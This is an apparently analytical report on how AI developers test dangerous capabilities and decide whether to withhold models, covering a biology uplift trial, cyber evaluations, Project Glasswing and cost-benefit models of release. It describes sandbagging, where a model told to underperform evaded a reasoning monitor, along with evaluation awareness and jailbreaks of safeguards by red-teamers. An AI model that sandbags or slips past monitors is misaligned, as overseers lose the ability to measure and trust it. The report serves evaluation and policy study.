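The biological thresholds depend partly on how much a model helps people, which a controlled trial measures most directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without misuse classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

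Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models being anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit.

The trial had too few successes to support a stronger conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main outcome therefore doesn't show that the models gave no help.

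After the trial, the researchers chose a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to AI models made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI access also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of people with access succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the interval includes no benefit.

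The participants' records help explain why the benefit was not larger. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a much larger figure from a different trial, in which non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Both findings can be true, because writing a workable plan is only part of the job, and Hong and colleagues measured whether people could do the physical work.

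Their trial also left out much of what a real project would require. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine. Models have also improved since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also note that researchers disagree about how much help to a beginner counts as meaningful. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the word "meaningful" without a number, so even a perfect trial that found exactly a 1.4-fold benefit would not show whether a model had crossed it.

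### Tests that understate or overstate the danger

Testers can miss an ability because they prompted the model badly, gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon. Researchers call this under-elicitation. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple supporting software so it can compare models over time. AISI says this understates what the models can do. On the ranges, where models had 40 times as many tokens, scores were still rising when the models reached the limit. An attacker who used more tokens might do better than AISI did. OpenAI likewise calls its results a lower bound.

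AISI needs the token limit partly because its shorter tasks are close to saturated. It uses these tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the estimate. Results can also depend on the kind of test. One open-weight model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

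A model may also notice that it is in a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether it would catch this, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a program that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but not that it does so by choice.

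The evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the commentator thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed "more signs of evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suspects sandbagging, because OpenAI's biology tests showed very little progress while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. That is possible, but different tests often give different results for ordinary reasons, and SecureBio's results were also mixed.

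Under-elicitation and sandbagging both make a model look less capable than it is. Other problems make it look more dangerous than it is. Astra scored higher on ExploitBench because it remembered published flaws, and nobody was defending AISI's networks. When Hong and colleagues ran their trial, models already beat experts on biology questions but did not clearly help beginners finish the work. A developer could therefore easily underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how much harm that would cause, so it can't correct its results by always adding a safety margin in one direction.

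### The "cannot rule out" rule

Developers often have to act before the evidence is clear. They can treat a threshold as crossed unless tests give good reason to think it hasn't been. OpenAI did this when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, 25 days before it confirmed the designation. It similarly treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said laboratory trials might eventually change that conclusion.

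The main argument for this rule is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A developer that treats a harmless model as dangerous loses time and money, but it can relax the safeguards later. If it treats a dangerous model as harmless, people may use the model to cause irreversible damage. If the second mistake were 20 times as bad as the first, the developer should take precautions whenever it thinks the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

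The alternative is to assume that a model is below a threshold until tests prove otherwise. With small samples, this would often miss models that had crossed it. If a threshold required a 10% success rate on The Last Ones, the April results would not have proved that Mythos Preview had crossed it, even though the model took over the whole network three times. Waiting for proof also takes time. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already out.

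But the precautions delayed Astra's release, and OpenAI expected the finished safeguards to interrupt even some work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI could justify the delay and interruptions because Astra turned out to meet the threshold. If it had not, users and defenders would have lost some of the model's benefits unnecessarily.

A precautionary label is also less informative than one based on measurement. Once a developer treats every new model as High for biology, the label no longer helps anyone compare them. The developer may have less reason to pay for a long trial, since its safeguards are already in place. A temporary precaution could then become permanent without anyone learning whether it was necessary.

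The rule also can't be applied literally, because no number of failed runs can rule out a very small chance of success. A developer that tried would have to treat every model as over every threshold, so in practice it must decide how much doubt is enough. OpenAI said that Astra's early results were "strong enough" to prevent it from ruling out Critical capability, but it did not say how strong that was. More testing would reduce the doubt about Astra's abilities, but OpenAI would still have to choose how much to accept.

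## Why was Claude Mythos Preview withheld, and what did that achieve?

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public learned about the model in March through a data leak, according to Nolan. On 7 April Anthropic announced it, published its test results and declined to make it generally available. The company instead set up Project Glasswing, a restricted release to organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

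Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

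Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that misuse classifiers monitored partners' cyber requests but did not block them, so that trusted defenders could do work that looks much like an attack.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In addition, it combined several flaws in the core of Linux to take full control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before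 the announcement.

Mythos Preview's larger gain was in turning flaws into working attacks. In one test, Anthropic gave its models a set of crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's protections removed, and asked them to build an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model on general release before Fable 5.

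Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes its hacking skill to training in coding, reasoning and acting independently. Developers therefore can't prevent this skill just by leaving hacking out of the training, because a model that gets much better at writing software will probably also get better at hacking it.

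Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the release. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps without trying to make them safe. It wanted defenders to repair as much as possible before those models appeared. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, estimated that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

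The case for Project Glasswing depends heavily on that forecast. A lead of several months justifies giving defenders a short head start, but only if they can make enough repairs in that time.

### Whether Anthropic's own rules required it

A footnote in the April system card states that the decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. It thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was quite uncertain about this.

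Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework with two levels of cyber risk. At the lower level, a model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people for large operations. At the higher level, it can run whole operations alone, develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a system. In June Anthropic put Mythos 5, which was slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, at the lower level. By the same reasoning Mythos Preview would belong there too, so by withholding it Anthropic apparently did more than either document required.

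People disagree about whether this reflects well on the policy. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* objects to the reading that the policy failed to control the release. The commenter argues that Anthropic restricted the model because of one specific threat, and that the footnote does not imply the model was dangerous in the more general ways the policy covers. That is a fair reading of the footnote, but because the policy did not cover cyber abilities, no written rule set out what would have to change before Anthropic could release a model like this one.

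Anthropic may also have broken a rule that did apply. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company was late in publishing the analysis its policy requires for a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published its analysis with the announcement on 7 April, but it says many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

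Anthropic published its first results on 22 May. They cover open-source projects that it had scanned itself. skybrian (2026), in *Project Glasswing*, and eido-askayo (2026), in *Project Glasswing Update*, relay figures from its post, and Openwall (2026), a site about open-source security, quotes its online dashboard. Together they give this picture:

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | All | High or critical severity |
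|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and 14% of the serious ones. Anthropic had disclosed only about 7% of the possible flaws the model had identified. Some of the model's findings will turn out to be wrong or less serious than it estimated. Based on the share confirmed so far, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be real and serious.

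The model found flaws faster than people could check them, report them, fix them and get the fixes to users. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average. This partly explains the low numbers, since maintainers may have learned of many flaws only days earlier. However, if the average covers only flaws already fixed, it leaves out the slowest cases.

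In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had repaired almost none of them. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details private, because attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw to find it. It follows the industry's usual practice of waiting up to 90 days before publishing a flaw, or around 45 days after a repair. For many of the early findings, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let others confirm later that it had the details in April, but outsiders could not check most of the findings in the meantime.

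By early June, the partners had also found over 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic announced that number without saying how many the partners had repaired. Even a complete count of repairs would not measure the harm prevented. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered flaws, and that organisations often take weeks or months to install a repair. Many of the repairs will therefore have prevented no attack, though some may have prevented very damaging ones.

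By late May, Project Glasswing had produced an enormous list of flaws to deal with but only a modest number of fixes. Giving the model to more organisations would mostly lengthen the list unless more people were available to write and test fixes. Anthropic seems to agree, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

### Unauthorised access and rival models

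The security of a restricted release depends on every participant. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, but doesn't describe what the group did with the model. If the group got the same service as the partners, its cyber requests would have been monitored but not blocked, so the freedom Anthropic gave trusted defenders could also have helped an intruder.

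Rivals caught up with Mythos Preview on some skills before others. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network as often as Mythos Preview had in April, but it was still well behind at writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, which gives a model up to 16 points for each flaw, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44.

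GPT-6 Astra then overtook Mythos Preview on that test too. OpenAI began releasing it about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months after Anthropic forecast that many companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months. One early rival does not prove the forecast wrong, but it suggests that defenders had less time than the forecast implied. Fortunately for them, OpenAI also held back its most advanced cyber functions from most users.

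### Who got access and who did not

Many critics objected to a private company making the decision. UN Today pointed out that Anthropic had decided who could use the model "with no government mandate or international oversight", in effect choosing who could prepare for a new kind of attack. Just Security called Project Glasswing a promising start but said it left too much to individual companies' judgment. The issue soon extended beyond Anthropic. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes a TIME article from April on how leading companies were increasingly restricting their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind.

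In Anthropic's defence, nobody else was ready to choose the partners. The company had been discussing the model with US officials, and it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this kind of work. Waiting for such a body in April would have shortened defenders' head start. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but it weakens as the programme continues. Anthropic could, for example, have published its selection criteria at the start. In June it said that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which at least gives outsiders a standard to debate.

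The choice of partners also left out most of the world. The first group was mainly US organisations, and Just Security reports that European allies were unhappy that a private American company was making decisions so important to their security. Schools, hospitals and utilities often can't afford strong defences, and some rely on old systems that nobody maintains any more. Just Security expects many such organisations to move to services run by a few large companies with access to the best models. That could make them safer, but it would also make everyone more dependent on those companies.

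Organisations without access still benefit when a partner repairs software they use. A hospital that has never heard of Project Glasswing is safer if Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows and the hospital installs the update. This is the best argument for starting with the makers of widely used software. Starting with them does not help with software that only one country or a few hospitals use, or with systems that nobody updates.

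Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access, and some of its donations were meant to help them handle the reports. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including providers of power, water and healthcare. The White House had reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme included roughly 200 organisations, at most about 0.1% of that number.

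### Marketing and weaker models

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. It said Anthropic's caution might be justified, but that the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt". Anthropic could attract attention by describing a frightening model that few people could test, and it lost little by waiting as long as the model was ahead of its competitors.

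Anthropic probably benefited from the publicity, but its claims had substance. Maintainers confirmed and repaired some of the flaws, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found it clearly ahead of earlier ones. UN Today adds that Anthropic was giving up revenue. A company can benefit from a true warning, so its motives are weak evidence of whether the model was dangerous. Independent tests are much better evidence, and in April outsiders had more of them than they had for GPT-2 in 2019.

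A different objection is that withholding Mythos Preview achieved little if weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's own tests partly support this. Opus 4.6, which was already public in April, had found the Firefox crashes that Anthropic later used to test Mythos Preview. Each of the 1,507 tasks in the CyberGym test involves reproducing a known flaw from a short description. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 67% of them and Mythos Preview in 83%. When Anthropic asked models to find flaws in up-to-date open-source programs without hints, Opus 4.8 caused a crash or worse in 61.5% of the programs and Mythos Preview in 76.7%.

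These gaps are fairly small, and an attacker could narrow them by running a weaker model more often. The gap in the Firefox test was far larger, at 8.8% versus 70.8%. Weaker models could therefore do much of the searching for flaws, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning a flaw into an attack. This difference makes the restriction easier to justify, since attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can often repair a flaw without one. It also suggests that defenders could have done more of the searching with public models and relied less on access to Mythos Preview. None of these tests shows whether a weaker model would have found the OpenBSD flaw.

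### What changed by June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release. Project Glasswing partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) focuses on the quick move from a handful of organisations to a public version.

Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers those requests instead. For cybersecurity, one program checks the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was about as capable as Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks. The public therefore got most of the new model's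 abilities, but Anthropic continued to withhold the cyber ability that had worried it in April.

Anthropic also tested whether people could get around the safeguards:

- An automated attacker could get Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8.
- In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Two succeeded, each on a single fairly simple task. The participants could not automate their attacks fully or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.
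- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

The Institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and planned to detect and stop attackers before they could use a jailbreak on a large scale. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days.

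On 2 June, one week before the launch, however, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards it needed. On 9 June it described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". It seems more plausible that Anthropic accepted a less ambitious solution than that it invented the missing safeguards in a week, since the public competition had already reached about 1,000 hours of work by 5 June. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it released were strong but imprecise, and it admitted they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but security professionals and biologists would notice them far more than most people.

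Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic did not argue that defenders had repaired enough flaws by then, and the figures from May would not have supported that argument.

Competition and money probably affected the timing as well. Nolan reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expected very high demand. It also said it had accepted broad safeguards to release the model sooner. None of this proves that commercial pressure caused the release, but a company with no reason to hurry could have waited for the Institute to finish testing. The new safeguards made a release possible, and competition is a likely reason Anthropic didn't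 spend longer improving them.

A US government order soon interrupted access to both models, but access later resumed. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing's members would move into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply for one of the program's three levels of access. This process is more open than the original selection of partners, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

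## How can the harm and the benefit of a release be compared?

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and later released Fable 5, it had to weigh possible attacks against the good that people could do with the models. The simplest way to compare the two is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the expected harm. The developer withholds the model if the expected harm is greater than the benefit that people would go without:

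*withhold if (probability of harm × size of harm) > benefit forgone*

Suppose a release would bring $2 billion in benefits, mostly because defenders would find and repair software flaws, but there is a 10% chance that criminals would use the model to do $5 billion in damage. The expected harm is $0.5 billion, which is less than the benefit, so the developer should release the model.

If the release also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, the expected harm rises by $10 billion and the developer should withhold the model. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm rises by only $1 billion and the developer should release it. The expected harm equals the expected benefit when the chance is about 1 in 67,000.

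Nobody can measure a probability that small. By the arithmetic for failed test runs, it would take about 250,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show that the chance was below 1 in 67,000. Someone therefore has to choose the probability by judgment, and that choice can affect the comparison more than everything the developer can measure.

A developer that ignored very small probabilities would ignore the worst disasters. If it counted every disaster anyone could imagine, it would release almost nothing. It would also struggle to justify withholding a model, because that model might have helped stop a pandemic. A 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a $100 trillion catastrophe has an expected benefit of $10 billion, which equals the expected harm from the same chance of causing one. A developer that counts remote harms should therefore also count remote benefits, though it may end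 up comparing two guesses.

### Marginal risk

The expected harm should include only the marginal risk of the release. For open-weight models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count the extra harm from deliberate misuse beyond what people could do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it, and apply them to the use of AI for finding software flaws:

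1. **Identify the threat.** Hackers, small groups or states could use a model to search for flaws automatically.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools for this. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to protect against all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders use the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build security in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
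4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models.
5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can also use models, for example to test more of their code and to watch for attacks.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The assessment assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

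Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But they found it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The studies had often disagreed because they covered different steps.

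The cyber conclusion is now out of date. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The experiment does not show that criminals are doing the same, but it casts doubt on the assumption that stronger models would leave the balance much as it was.

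Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the marginal risk against the benefits or account for the downsides of withholding the model, and it cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Releasing a model can help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from published research. It leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth.

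Attackers gain little from publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill or money to use it. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific paper mainly helps experts, while model weights are especially useful to people who could not afford to train the model.

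Defenders also gain little from information they already had or cannot use. Beyond that, their gain depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can spread. Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a repair within weeks and send it out over the internet. Disclosure helps much less with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Disclosure helps even less with nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

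Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices.

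A model like Mythos Preview attacks software, so by these factors its release should be easier to defend against than a voice cloner's. But a patch protects only the people who install it. *php2shell*, a blog post by the security company Hacktron, discusses two critical flaws in PHP that were disclosed in October 2026. About 69% of websites whose server language can be identified use PHP. A patch was available, but Hacktron expects some systems to stay vulnerable for months or years. For cyber models, how quickly patches spread may matter more than how quickly they can be written.

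Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing. If five laboratories each assume that the other four will release a model, all five can release it and each can claim to have added nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This approach conflicts with a strict use of marginal risk, in which a model that is already available lowers the harm attributed to the next one. Marginal risk is the better estimate of what a single release will change, but the field-wide question is better for setting a rule that many developers will follow, because the rule itself affects which substitutes exist.

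### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts several of these factors into a mathematical model. The preprint starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar ability. It compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a service or by permission.
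- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model first, and the developer publishes the weights with safeguards after a fixed time.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately with few safeguards.

The model includes three groups outside the laboratory. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they cannot get the original. The number of opportunistic adversaries grows as access gets easier. The defenders are a large, scattered group of organisations and software maintainers, many with little money.

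Under controlled access, skilled adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ_S per year, and defenders at a rate of λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ years. Commey starts with λ_S = 0.95, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and λ_D = 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. A substitute can come from theft, a rival's release, independent development or several other routes, and the rates for separate routes add up. For example, if theft has a rate of 0.5 and rival releases a rate of 1, the total is 1.5 and the average wait is eight months.

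The model gives less weight to later years, using a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ has the ability for this share of the weighted future:

*λ / (λ + ρ)*

At the starting values, this share is 73% for skilled adversaries and 67% for defenders. The share rises with λ, so under restriction, skilled adversaries have more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

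At the starting values, skilled adversaries have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing usable weights raises both groups' chance of access to 100%. Defenders gain more, which favors release if only these two groups are compared. But opportunistic attackers might have almost no chance of finding a substitute, in which case publication would increase their access the most.

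Skilled adversaries may also do more than defenders with what they gain. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. Release then adds slightly more to the adversaries' ability (0.68 units) than to the defenders' (0.61).

A simplified version of the model shows how much a fast substitute can change the decision. Let *K* be the harm that skilled adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Let *V* be the value of everything else that changes when the developer publishes the weights, which means the benefits and the help to defenders, minus opportunistic misuse and losses that nobody can reverse. Rearranging Commey's equations, publishing the weights is better than controlled access when

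*V > K × ρ / (λ_S + ρ)*

The right-hand side is the harm from skilled adversaries that withholding would prevent. Withholding prevents about 27% of *K* if they need just over a year on average to find a substitute, but only about 10% if they need four months. Faster substitution weakens the case for withholding. But if *V* is negative, because opportunistic misuse and permanent losses outweigh the benefits, controlled access is better however fast skilled adversaries find substitutes.

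### Whether defenders can act in time

A defender-first window works only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which the selected defenders finish this work, and τ (tau) the length of the window in years. Commey gives the chance of success as

*μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))*

The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

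If μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 3, defenders need almost five months on average and adversaries need four. The first part is then 2.5/5.5, or 45%, and with a window of half a year, the second is 94%. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 43%. The table shows what happens if one of these inputs changes.

| Change | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| The window lasts three months | 34% |
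| The window never closes | 45% |
| Adversaries take twice as long | 54% |
| Defenders work twice as fast | 61% |

Extending the window beyond six months barely helps, because adversaries will probably have found a substitute by then. Helping defenders work faster helps much more. If these inputs are roughly right, money for testing and installing repairs buys more protection than extra months of exclusive access. Commey recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested repairs and the number of systems they protect. This would suit Project Glasswing, an actual period of exclusive access in which finding flaws went much faster than repairing them.

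The formula assumes that adversaries are equally likely to find a substitute at any moment, including the first day. A rival's next release may be more predictable. If the substitute arrived after exactly four months, defenders would have about a 57% chance of finishing first. The formula also ignores leaks and repairs that don't work, and it treats all the selected defenders as one typical case. A 43% chance could therefore mean that most organisations have a fair chance of being ready in time, or that large ones usually are and small ones almost never are.

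### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares all four policies with a fuller model that adds up benefits and harms over time. The scores have no natural unit, so only their order and the gaps between them matter. Commey also ran the model on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, first within a reference range for each input and then within narrower and wider ranges. The percentages in the table show how often each policy scored best.

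| Policy | Score at the starting values | Reference range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The defender-first window leads by only 0.045 at the starting values, compared with a median lead of 0.227 across the 2,048 combinations. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it should not be read as a recommendation. The window keeps its lead if defenders need longer than adversaries to start using published weights, and safeguarded release overtakes it only when defenders are sufficiently faster.

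The percentages are shares of the combinations, not probabilities. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate different possibilities, without using data, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Controlled access is the better policy in 7.7% of the combinations in the narrow range and 32.3% in the wide one. Someone could defend either policy by choosing suitable ranges.

Commey's results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is the best option in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. That share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly and the quarter where they find them fastest. The size of the ordinary benefits of release also has a large effect. The number of new attackers a release would create and the good it would do can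 therefore matter more than which attackers withholding would delay.

Commey's model also leaves the problem of tiny probabilities unsolved. It treats the permanent losses from open release as a single expected cost, which the user has to supply. Anyone who believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe can make that cost large enough that the result favors controlled access.

The scores also reflect harms and benefits to society as a whole. A laboratory may rank the options differently. Controlled access protects its subscription income, and publishing weights can attract customers while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

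### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones, which is one factor in substitution. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index, up from its October 2025 estimate of about three. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

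The lag seems to be longer for cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 months on short tasks and almost 7 on a simulated company network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and reported a lag of 6 to 7 months in October for the newer GLM-5.3.

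Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

These lags suggest that withholding a model gives defenders months, not years. But as Commey warns, the lags are not the same as λ_S. An adversary might steal a model's weights long before a rival publishes anything comparable. On the other hand, publication does not guarantee that people can use a model. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, which a state can buy more easily than a small criminal group or a hospital can.

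A new open-weight model gives both adversaries and defenders a substitute for a withheld one, so its release raises λ_S and λ_D together. When the lag is short, withholding a model prevents less harm, but excluded defenders also lose less, because they too can soon download something similar. A short lag therefore does not show that adversaries are getting ahead of defenders.

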